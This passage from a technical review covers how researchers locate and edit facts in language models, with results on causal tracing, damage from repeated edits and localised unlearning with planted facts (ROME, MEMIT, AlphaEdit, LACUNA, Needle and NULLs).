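The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in this score, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well on facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). Tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that engineers usually edit, but editing the usual layers still changed those facts.

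The 94.7 percent figure makes the result look stronger than it is. ROME scored above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably came from failures at that layer, which left little for tracing to explain.

Hase and colleagues' further tests are more convincing. They tried four editing methods on several tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to answer correctly despite noise in the subject, a task they designed to resemble tracing and consider of little practical use.

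They conclude that tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network, whereas editing requires a place where a change can alter the answer. An edit at one layer may override what several other layers contribute. They still consider tracing informative about how models recall facts, and ROME works better at the last token of the subject, as tracing suggested. Their experiments covered only short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters.

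Later work also suggests that one well-chosen layer can serve for most facts. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of three models, using a corrected version of ROME called R-ROME. On CounterFact, the best fixed layer for each model came within 1.3 points of choosing the best layer separately for every fact. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a set of biographies:

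| Choice of layer on WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Best fixed layer | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Layer chosen by causal tracing | 68.9% | 68.2% |

This comparison gives the fixed layer an advantage, because Datta and colleagues chose it using the test facts. They also report that a layer chosen on separate data works well. To avoid trying every layer, they propose a gradient-based attribution score that uses both the old answer and the new one, and they found better layers with it than with tracing. Attribution may therefore be useful for choosing one layer for a whole model, even if tracing scores are a poor guide for individual facts.

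One reason for tracing's poor results may be that the layer it identifies changes with the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing located the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence.

Results from models that process sound or images are mixed. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), edits worked better at layers with larger tracing effects. But *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that choosing layers by tracing, instead of always editing the last three, raised the success rate of edits in Gemma3 only from 94.8 to 95.2 percent.

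Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the relationship between tracing effects and edit success can vary even between similar models. A masked diffusion model starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Park and Jo measured tracing effects at the last token of the subject, then edited four neighbouring layers at a time and compared the tracing effects with the success of the edits across the network. The rank correlation was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. In Dream, edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had fallen.

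The low correlation doesn't seem to come from a fault in tracing. Park and Jo also located facts in Dream by multiplying activations by gradients and by setting feed-forward outputs to zero, and the results of each method had a correlation of 0.98 with those from tracing. LLaDA's high correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages across layers and doesn't predict which facts are easy to edit. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

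Even a well-chosen layer does not guarantee a successful edit. In LLaDA, edits succeeded for 92 percent of single-token answers but only 27 percent of four-token answers. Park and Jo had optimised the edits with every answer token blank, whereas the model fills in a longer answer step by step. When they also optimised on partly filled answers, the success rate rose to 73 percent with the same layers edited.

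### Looking up a fact and reading it out

Hase and colleagues compared whole layers, and their edits targeted the model's final answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localisation can help if engineers distinguish between two stages of recall. When a model reads an athlete's name, some feed-forward layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the internal representation of the name. Other components, mostly later in the network, read out this information and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the answer, so they can favour the components that read out the fact. Changing those components may block one way of giving the answer but leave the fact in the model.

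Guo and colleagues studied two Gemma models and Llama-3-8B, which each have 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find the lookup layers for sports facts, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. They chose the feed-forward layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models.

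This method needs a small number of possible answers, so they used a different method for CounterFact. They first identified the components that directly affected the final answer, then measured which feed-forward layers influenced the answer through those components. They treated those layers as the lookup layers. The methods selected quite different parts of the network. For an edit of 16 CounterFact facts, causal tracing selected 36 percent of the lookup parameters. Attribution patching selected only 9 percent of them, but 60 percent of the parameters in the feed-forward layers that read facts out.

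For each selection, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the chosen components. The training rewarded the new false answers, correct answers to other facts and good predictions of general text. The lookup, output-based and random selections had the same number of trainable parameters. For comparison, they also fine-tuned random feed-forward layers, all feed-forward layers, and the whole model. In a separate check, they deleted weights instead of retraining them and compared the methods at equal numbers of deleted weights.

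The main task was to make the model assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes. All the methods did about equally well on the wording used in training. On multiple-choice questions, editing the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than editing any other selection of components.

They also trained the models to forget the sport of every basketball player:

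| Components trained | Forgotten facts, original wording | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Other sports facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
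| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching selected components that read facts out. After these were edited, the model gave no correct answers in the original wording but still got about three quarters of the multiple-choice questions right. Training the whole model avoided most of this problem, so editing the lookup layers had a much smaller advantage over it. Accuracy with the lookup-layer edit was 8.6 points lower on the forgotten facts and 1.8 points higher on MMLU than with whole-model training.

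The score of 11 percent doesn't show that the model lost the facts. It is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four options. All the forgotten athletes played basketball, so the model could have scored this low just by learning to avoid that answer. The edits to randomly chosen athletes are better evidence because they involved all three sports.

On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers again did best on multiple-choice questions. Editing other selections changed answers about similar subjects slightly more often. When Guo and colleagues deleted equal numbers of weights instead, they found no significant differences between the selections on similar subjects or paraphrases.

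They also ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test, retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63 percent of the facts after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among the three sports would give about 33 percent, so the 20 percent result is not evidence that the original facts returned.

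However, the appendix describes editing random components, random feed-forward layers, all feed-forward layers or the whole model as "competitive" in this test. The test therefore shows that causal tracing was a poor way to choose components, but it is only weak evidence that editing the lookup layers prevents relearning better than editing a random selection. The random selections may even have been at a disadvantage, because Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended on the selection, but reused rates tuned for other selections on the random ones.

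This was also the only task on which the methods could be compared on relearning. When the sport of every basketball player was changed, retraining on half of the players naturally restored the answer for the rest, and every method regained full accuracy. On CounterFact, no method regained more than 7 percent, so the test was too weak to distinguish them.

Classifiers trained on the edited models' activations support Guo and colleagues' explanation. The original sport was still almost perfectly detectable in the early layers after output-based edits, and was least detectable after edits to the lookup layers. But they had used the same kind of classifier to find those layers, so the test favours their method. In Gemma-2-9B, editing the whole model or random feed-forward layers did about as well.

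Choosing the lookup layers also took some human judgement. Guo and colleagues left out some attention heads that affected the representation of an athlete's sport because those heads could have other roles. An engineer would have to repeat this analysis for each model and type of fact.

Guo and colleagues' results also conflict less with ROME than they first appear to. ROME edits feed-forward layers at the subject's name, where Meng and colleagues believed the model looks facts up. The edits that failed in Guo and colleagues' experiments fine-tuned the components that scored highest for their effect on the answer, which were often later in the network.

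### Damage from repeated edits

Meng and colleagues designed ROME to edit one fact at a time, but keeping a model up to date could require thousands of successive edits. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the original version failed within 100 successive edits, while R-ROME, which computes the subject's key more consistently, withstood 5,000. But *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every method it tested on Llama-3.1-8B deteriorated over a long series of edits.

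MEMIT, ROME's successor, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It can still destroy abilities unrelated to the edits. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), 100 successive MEMIT edits to medical facts reduced Llama's scores on general-knowledge questions and school maths problems to zero.

AlphaEdit, a later method, preserved most of these abilities. It restricts each update ΔW so that it has no effect on a collection of keys K₀ for knowledge the model should keep:

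ΔW · K₀ = 0

In practice, this protection is only approximate because engineers estimate these keys from a limited sample. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that small unwanted changes can therefore accumulate over many edits. Newer methods try to reduce these changes, for example by updating the protected directions as editing continues.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, tracked the damage over 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, made in batches of 100. With MEMIT, scores on general language tasks fell to nearly zero after 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit lasted longer but collapsed after 8,000.

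To explain the collapse, Zhang and colleagues decomposed each edited weight matrix into separate directions of different strength:

W = Σ σᵢ · uᵢ · vᵢᵀ

Each term turns an input along vᵢ into an output along uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. A few of the strongest terms, with 5 percent of the total strength, recovered about 63 percent of the model's performance. Random changes of equal size did far more damage along the strong directions than along the weak ones. During 2,000 MEMIT edits, the strong directions gradually rotated until they were almost perpendicular to where they started, and performance collapsed over the same period.

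Zhang and colleagues therefore developed REVIVE, which removes any part of an update that involves the strong directions. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86 percent of their general performance after 10,000 edits. This supports their explanation, but some of the benefit may come from REVIVE making smaller changes to the weights overall. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased a standard measure of the weight matrix's size from 106 to 20,947, but only to 163 with REVIVE.

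REVIVE protected related facts less well than general ability. For similar subjects, the unedited Llama-3 assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the edit's new answer 89.7 percent of the time. After 10,000 edits, this fell to 48.1 percent with MEMIT alone and 62.2 percent with MEMIT and REVIVE. Choosing randomly between the two answers would give 50 percent. An engineer who checked only general ability would miss most of this damage.

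Conversely, edits can succeed while the model's general performance drops. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to two chat models. AlphaEdit lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score to 27.5 percent and MEMIT lowered Mistral-7B's to 24.3 percent, both close to guessing. In both cases, every edit still succeeded and the standard check on similar subjects showed nothing unusual.

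AlphaEdit failed much sooner in Anand's experiment than in Zhang and colleagues'. This may be because the models differed, but Anand also used 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate the statistics that AlphaEdit and MEMIT rely on.

Anand found that edits that left general ability almost intact had a less obvious side effect on how the model uses retrieved documents. Many deployed systems supply such documents, and the model can answer from them or from its own memory. Anand tested this with facts that the edits had not targeted, giving Qwen a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for each question. The gentle fine-tuning in the table used settings Anand chose so that the edits would succeed without affecting similar subjects.

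| Edit to Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | Perplexity | Accuracy with conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 9.8 | 59.2% |
| Gentle fine-tuning | 62.8% | 29.0 | 47.1% |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 11.5 | 45.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 30.7 | 2.9% |

Gentle fine-tuning left MMLU scores unchanged but lowered accuracy by 12 points on questions paired with conflicting documents. The conflicting-document tests were deliberately difficult, with misleading evidence for every question, so the loss would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

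A comparison with random noise suggests that the damage was specific to editing. Anand added noise of the same size as the edits to the same layers and measured whether the model was still most confident when it chose the right source. The noise hardly affected this, whereas MEMIT and gentle fine-tuning made it much worse. Even noise strong enough to lower the MMLU score to 37.3 percent did slightly less harm on this measure than MEMIT.

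The damage also depended on interactions between layers. MEMIT had changed five layers. When Anand applied each layer's change separately to the original model, none had much effect on how the model weighed documents against its memory. Together, the five changes reduced the variation in this preference from fact to fact by 38 percent, about 13 times the sum of their separate effects.

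## Unlearning when the storage location is known

When an edit to a few chosen components fails, the attribution scores may have identified the wrong components, in which case better scores would help. Or the scores may have been right, but editing the components that store a fact has no advantage over editing others. Researchers can't tell which explanation is correct in an ordinary model because they don't know where it stores the fact. Comparing the scores with those from a second attribution method only shows whether the two methods agree.

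Researchers can separate the two explanations by choosing some components in advance and letting only those change while the model learns new facts. They can then test whether attribution scores find the chosen components. They can also edit those components without using the scores, an approach known as oracle localisation. If this works no better than editing other components, more accurate scores are unlikely to help.

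### Finding planted neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted 156 sentences in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models' training data predated 2021, and each sentence defined something that became well known that year, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1 or 1 percent of the feed-forward neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence.

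They then compared five ways of scoring neurons. Zero-out ablates one neuron at a time. Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of its output weights. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at points between zero and the neuron's actual activation. Slimming and Hard Concrete, both adapted from pruning, score all neurons together by training a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while the model can still reproduce the sentence. Hard Concrete also pushes each mask value towards fully on or fully off.

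Chang and colleagues also tested texts that the models had memorised during original training and stored in unknown locations. They removed the highest-scoring neurons for one text and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in that text and in other memorised texts. These are the results for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with text planted in 0.1 percent of neurons in the first experiment and 0.5 percent of neurons removed in the second.

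| Score | Planted neurons found, choosing 0.1% | Planted neurons found, choosing 0.5% | Accuracy lost on target text (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorised texts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 48.5% | 86.7% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 48.3% | 73.9% | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Activations | 21.6% | 52.5% | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.0% | 30.2% | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-out | 16.5% | 26.6% | 25.9 | 2.5 |
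| Random | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All five scores did far better than random selection, so attribution carries information about location. But Hard Concrete found 86.7 percent of the planted neurons only when it selected five times as many neurons as had been planted, so about five in six of its selections were not planted. Zero-out did badly even though it measures each neuron's effect directly. Chang and colleagues think the two pruning methods did best because they consider many neurons at once, which fits the earlier example of max(a, b), where removing a or b alone reveals nothing.

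Hard Concrete damaged other texts most, partly because it erased more of the target text. The comparison with integrated gradients is fairer when Hard Concrete removes 0.1 percent of neurons and integrated gradients removes 0.5 percent, because the two then erase similar amounts of the target. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the target fell by 29.0 points with Hard Concrete and 30.3 with integrated gradients, while accuracy on other texts fell by 3.7 and 2.1 points. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 29.2 and 32.3 points on the target and by 3.8 and 4.9 points on other texts. Finding more of the planted neurons did not reliably make deletion more precise.

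The side effects appeared among similar texts. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also made the model forget other addresses. Removing the neurons for poems, Shakespeare or Bible passages likewise affected other texts in that group. Hard Concrete may have failed to distinguish between neurons that belong to similar texts, or the model may use the same neurons for all of them, in which case no attribution score could separate them. Chang and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

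Removing neurons across many layers erased a text more effectively than removing the same number from a single layer. The one exception was an early layer whose removal damaged every memorised text.

### Random regions compared with the true one

Deleting neurons can erase a text only if those neurons help produce it. Fine-tuning is more flexible, because changing one part of a model can cancel the effect of knowledge stored in another. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested localised unlearning. This method trains a model to forget while updating only the components that supposedly hold the target knowledge.

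The experiments used chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (7 billion), along with TOFU's 4,000 questions about fictional authors. A tenth of the questions formed the forget set, whose content the model should lose, and the rest formed the retain set, whose content it should keep. The experiments involved value vectors, each of which holds the output weights of one feed-forward neuron.

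Lee and colleagues used three attribution methods, each to select about 10 percent of these vectors. The first was the Activations score from Chang and colleagues. The second, WAGLE, multiplies weights by gradients on the forget set and subtracts a penalty for interfering with the retain set. The third, MemFlex, picks vectors with large gradients on the forget set that point in a different direction from those on the retain set. Lee and colleagues then trained only the selected vectors, using negative preference optimisation (NPO), and compared the results with training a random 10 percent.

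To avoid comparing the methods at one arbitrary point, they measured the whole trade-off, starting from how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest:

extraction strength = 1 − (shortest opening needed / length of the answer)

If an answer has 20 tokens and the model can finish it given the first 5, the extraction strength is 0.75. Unlearning should lower this value on the forget set and leave it high on the retain set. Blending the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions, from all original to all unlearned, gives a curve of retention against forgetting. The area under this curve is the main measure. For a model that began with perfect recall, an area of 1 would mean forgetting without any loss, and 0.5 would mean that each gain in forgetting came with an equal loss in retention.

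Forget quality was also recorded at the point where the model's general usefulness had fallen to 95 percent of its original level. The score measures how closely the model resembles one that never learned the forget set, and values nearer zero are better.

| Vectors trained | Llama: area / forget quality | OLMo: area / forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 / −14.87 | 0.582 / −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 / −16.84 | 0.542 / −14.44 |
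| WAGLE | 0.525 / −16.61 | 0.517 / −15.17 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 / −15.97 | 0.508 / −16.53 |

Random selection did best in every column. On Llama, its lead over WAGLE in area is smaller than the standard deviation between random draws (0.005), so the two are effectively tied on that measure. On OLMo, the gaps are much larger than the variation between random draws.

The vectors with high scores were influential, though. Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each method until the model had forgotten nearly everything it was supposed to forget, and the vectors chosen by Activations and WAGLE needed only a sixth of the rate that random vectors needed. Presumably those vectors also mattered for the facts the model was supposed to keep.

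WAGLE did not clearly beat random selection in other set-ups either. With 5 percent of the vectors, or with RMU as the unlearning method, its area was 0.005 higher than with random selection, but its forget quality was worse. Lee and colleagues also repeated WAGLE's original procedure, which trains the top 80 percent of individual weights, and random selection again did slightly better. That last test is weak because a random 80 percent includes about four fifths of the weights that WAGLE selects.

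These results could still mean that the scores were poor, so Lee and colleagues planted the facts in known locations. They first trained each model on the retain set, updating all its weights. They then chose 10 percent of the value vectors at random and taught the model the forget set by updating only those. Finally, they ran the unlearning either on these planted vectors or on another 10 percent chosen at random from the rest. They repeated this with five draws of vectors and four unlearning objectives, which were NPO, RMU, weighted gradient ascent and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Weighted gradient ascent most strongly suppresses tokens that the model predicts confidently, and DPO trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know".

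The table gives the area under the curve. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if location had no effect.

| Objective | Llama: random / true region | p-value | OLMo: random / true region | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 / 0.593 | 0.61 | 0.609 / 0.605 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.625 / 0.619 | 0.71 | 0.638 / 0.639 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.497 / 0.492 | 0.66 | 0.561 / 0.568 | 0.36 |
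| RMU | 0.506 / 0.502 | 0.37 | 0.437 / 0.439 | 0.62 |

The true region did better in four of the eight comparisons and the random region in the other four. Forget quality did not differ significantly either, with p-values between 0.31 and 0.72. Five draws are too few to rule out a small advantage for the true region, but a large one is unlikely because the average areas never differed by more than 0.007. A smaller test on invented phone numbers and email addresses gave 0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for a random one (p = 0.44).

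Lee and colleagues considered whether the unlearning objectives were to blame, since none of the four specifies how training should reach the goal. They therefore gave the Llama model a more exact target, training it to reproduce, layer by layer, the feed-forward outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. Training the random vectors came about as close to this target as training the planted ones.

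They conclude that no single region has to change for a model to forget, because changing any of many different sets of weights can produce the same result. This agrees with what Hase and colleagues found for editing facts, but the evidence here is stronger because the storage location is known.

When unlearning changes only random vectors, the planted vectors keep exactly the values that encoded the facts. The model has learned to compensate for the stored facts, and later training might undo that compensation. Lee and colleagues could not have detected this because they tested what the model could recite only straight after unlearning. It is also uncertain whether facts confined to a tenth of the vectors behave like facts learned in ordinary training.

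### Personal data in chosen weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts more realistically and added a fine-tuning test. They continued the original training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 percent of the individual weights outside the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks of layers. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three formed the retain set, so the details to be forgotten occupied 15 percent of the eligible weights.

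Smaller shares didn't work. With 1 or 2 percent of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough details to be useful.

For each type of detail, Boglioni and colleagues selected 100 people whose details the model should forget and 100 whose details it should keep. They compared AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO with an oracle that applied gradient difference only to the forget set's weights. SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO that doesn't try to locate where details are stored.

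They measured precision by scoring each weight on how much it had changed, or on how far the change reversed what the planting had done. They then computed the ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight scores higher than a randomly chosen weight outside the planted set. A value of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. They tried several ways to score the changes and reported the highest result for each method.

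The table gives the results for email addresses. The forget and retain columns show the share of answer tokens that the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Method | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU (points) | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
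| 1B | Oracle | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 9.8% | 100.0% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B | Oracle | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

SimNPO made the models forget most of the addresses while hardly favouring the planted weights, so successful forgetting is poor evidence that an edit has changed the place where a model stores a fact. The oracle could change only planted weights, so its high AUC is not a finding in itself. The AlphaEdit result is also weak evidence about causal tracing, because Boglioni and colleagues edited layers that earlier work had recommended and didn't run a trace on these models.

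The side effects differed greatly on the larger model. SimNPO lowered its MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail, whereas the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5 points. MemFlex had a less visible side effect, although it looks as good as the oracle in the table. After MemFlex's edit, the 7-billion-parameter model still ranked the right tokens first for the details it was supposed to keep, but it gave the full answers a probability of 0.0 percent, compared with 99.9 percent after the oracle's edit.

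The forget and retain sets always covered different types of detail, for example driver's licence numbers to forget and email addresses to keep. Boglioni and colleagues chose this arrangement because some methods did poorly when both sets covered the same type. It makes the task easier, since a model could do well by becoming unable to answer any question about driver's licences, and the retain set would not reveal this damage.

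### Leakage after fine-tuning

For the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models to answer questions about other invented people, whose details the models had memorised but who belonged to neither set. They then made 200 attempts to extract each forgotten detail and counted the people for whom at least one attempt succeeded.

AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. AlphaEdit's leakage is weak evidence of relearning, because even before any fine-tuning, the smaller model correctly predicted 63 percent of the tokens it was supposed to have forgotten.

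SimNPO limited leakage of phone numbers and driver's licence numbers as well as the oracle did, even though it barely favoured the planted weights. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7-billion-parameter model, despite an AUC of 0.500. Overall, the larger model leaked much less than the smaller one, but Boglioni and colleagues can't tell whether unlearning was more thorough or their attack was too weak at that size.

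Some details may be harder to forget than others. When the larger model still leaked email addresses after unlearning with SimNPO or the oracle, they mostly belonged to the same people under both methods, though the numbers were small.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Their experiment can't establish this, because the oracle differed from the other methods in both training objective and location. They don't report testing gradient difference on a random 15 percent of the weights or on the whole model, so the objective alone might explain the oracle's results. This is plausible, since Deeb and Roger found that invented birthdays stayed mostly forgotten after gradient difference without any localisation.

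### Reconciling the two experiments

The experiments seem to disagree about whether the true location helps, but they tested different things.

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit planted | Whole value vectors | Individual weights |
| Share holding the forget set | 10% | 15% |
| Where the retain set was learned | All weights, including the planted region | Weights separate from the forget set's |
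| Objective | The same for true and random regions | Gradient difference for the oracle only |
| Random region tested | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning after unlearning | No | Yes |

Collateral damage probably depends most on where the retain set is stored. Boglioni and colleagues reserved separate weights for the retain set, so editing the forget set's weights could not change them, which gave the oracle a built-in advantage. Lee and colleagues first trained the retain set into the whole model, so editing the planted vectors could damage both kinds of facts. Their setup is closer to what engineers face, because ordinary training doesn't assign separate weights to facts that somebody will later want removed.

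Lee and colleagues provide better evidence on the immediate trade-off between forgetting and retention because they varied only the location. The question of durability is still open. Answering it would require applying the same objective to planted and random weights, adjusting until both had forgotten equally, and then fine-tuning both in the same way. Guo and colleagues' edits to lookup layers leave a similar question open, because random selections were competitive in their relearning test.

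### Deleting the vector for a concept

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for where models store knowledge they had learned naturally. They compared each value vector with the model's vocabulary to see which tokens it promotes. For example, one vector in Llama-2-7B-chat promoted "Harry", "Hog", "Row", "Herm" and "wand". They used GPT-4 to help screen the candidates for clear themes, then reviewed the best ones by hand.

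*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also presents ConceptVectors, a benchmark of 105 concepts in Llama and 180 in OLMo-7B. Each vector that remained after earlier filtering was kept only if adding random noise to it substantially changed the model's answers about the associated concept, while answers about five other concepts stayed similar.

Unlearning by fine-tuning hardly changed these vectors. Hong and colleagues measured the overlap between each vector's top tokens before and after unlearning, dividing the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. On Llama, the overlap was at least 98 percent. They compared fine-tuning with an oracle called Needle, which adds noise to the concept's vector and then applies gradient ascent only to that vector. Needle changes less than 0.001 percent of the model's weights. The next table gives the overlap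 between the model's answers before and after the edit, where 1 means identical wording.

| Method | Llama: target concept / other concepts | OLMo: target concept / other concepts | Top tokens unchanged, Llama / OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.131 / 0.235 | 0.148 / 0.059 | 0.988 / 0.969 |
| NPO with a penalty for other changes | 0.195 / 0.298 | 0.191 / 0.173 | 0.980 / 0.970 |
| MEMIT, adapted to maximise uncertainty | 0.036 / 0.349 | 0.053 / 0.319 | 0.813 / 0.592 |
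| Needle | 0.462 / 0.534 | 0.313 / 0.447 | 0.022 / 0.006 |

Needle destroyed the information in the vector but left much of the model's knowledge about the concept, so other parts of the model must hold some of it too. On Llama, it also changed answers about other concepts almost as much as answers about the target concept. MEMIT changed answers about the target far more than Needle did. It also changed answers about other concepts more, but the gap between target and other concepts was larger. Any rewording lowers the overlap score, so a low score doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

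As a control, Hong and colleagues damaged a randomly chosen concept vector instead, and the answers about the target concept hardly changed. This is good evidence that the selected vectors matter for their concepts, but it is not good evidence that targeting them reduces collateral damage.

They also tested jailbreaks on ten Llama concepts, chosen to overlap as little as possible. After unlearning with gradient difference, two specially written prompts raised the activation of the concept's vector from 2.14 to about 3.1, which is consistent with fine-tuning having suppressed the knowledge and the prompts having reactivated it. A prompt in a language with little training data lowered the activation instead, so jailbreaks don't all work through this vector.

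With Needle, the jailbreaks recovered almost none of the target concept. The overlap on that concept stayed at or below 0.05, while the overlap on other concepts was 0.7 to 0.8. Fine-tuning methods that preserved other concepts equally well left the target overlap more than 0.4 higher. These results for Needle are much better than those in the table, probably because Hong and colleagues used hand-picked concepts and varied the strength of the edit. On OLMo, Needle's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller, a little over 0.1.

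The benchmark is a best case for localisation because it contains only concepts that have a clear vector and for which damaging that vector had little effect on other topics. Hong and colleagues describe Needle's performance as effectively an upper limit for methods on this benchmark, but MEMIT's lower scores on the target concepts show that this can't apply to every measure. They didn't fine-tune the edited models to see whether the concepts returned.

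### Planning for removal during training

Knowledge in a finished model may be too spread out to remove cleanly, so developers can try to confine it during training. The training procedure then determines where the knowledge is stored, so they don't need attribution scores to find it. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes several earlier designs. FlexOlmo (2025) gives each data source its own expert module, which a developer can leave out later. Other researchers used masks during training to send chosen data to a subset of the weights, much as Boglioni and colleagues did. Such designs need separate components for each source, which becomes impractical with millions of sources, and they limit what the model can learn from all the sources together.

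The new design, NULLs, lets sources share components. Some feed-forward neurons, called the backbone, are active on all text. The rest form a pool of "sinks", and each source activates a small, randomly assigned set of them. In the main experiment, each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each source used 100 of those sinks. To unlearn a source, the developer stops the model from activating that source's sinks.

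The separation arises during training. When a fact appears in only one source, both the backbone and that source's sinks receive updates for it. Updates from other sources keep disturbing the backbone, but the sinks are active on far fewer texts, so they learn the fact sooner. Once they have, the loss on that fact is low, and further updates do little to store it in the backbone. Facts that appear in many sources still accumulate in the backbone.

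Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each as a separate source. When they switched off an article's sinks, the model lost most facts that appeared only in that article but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. A few of the facts unique to the article survived, and a model retrained without the article could also work these out. In a standard model, NPO and gradient ascent damaged the shared facts about as fast as they removed the unique ones.

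In another experiment, they trained a model on web text and the Harry Potter books, then switched off the books' sinks and fine-tuned it on part of the books. Its loss on the remaining text fell no faster than that of a model that had never seen the books, whereas the same fine-tuning reversed NPO on a standard model within 10 steps. This tests relearning more directly than LACUNA does, because the fine-tuning text came from the removed material itself. The model that had never seen the books also serves as a baseline for how much learning to expect from the new data alone. Ordinary abilities did not suffer measurably, with an average of 56.0 percent on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5 percent for a standard model of the same size.

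These tests assume that the sinks stay off. The weights still contain the information, so anyone with a copy of the model who knows how it assigns sinks could switch them on again. Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting a source's sink neurons permanently to zero, but their experiments only deactivated them. Permanent deletion would quickly cause collateral damage because the sources share neurons. Each article uses 1.25 percent of the pool, so after n deletions the share of sinks that remain is about

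(1 − 0.0125)ⁿ

This falls to half after 55 of the 6 million articles are deleted. A developer who expects many permanent deletions would need a much larger pool or less sharing.

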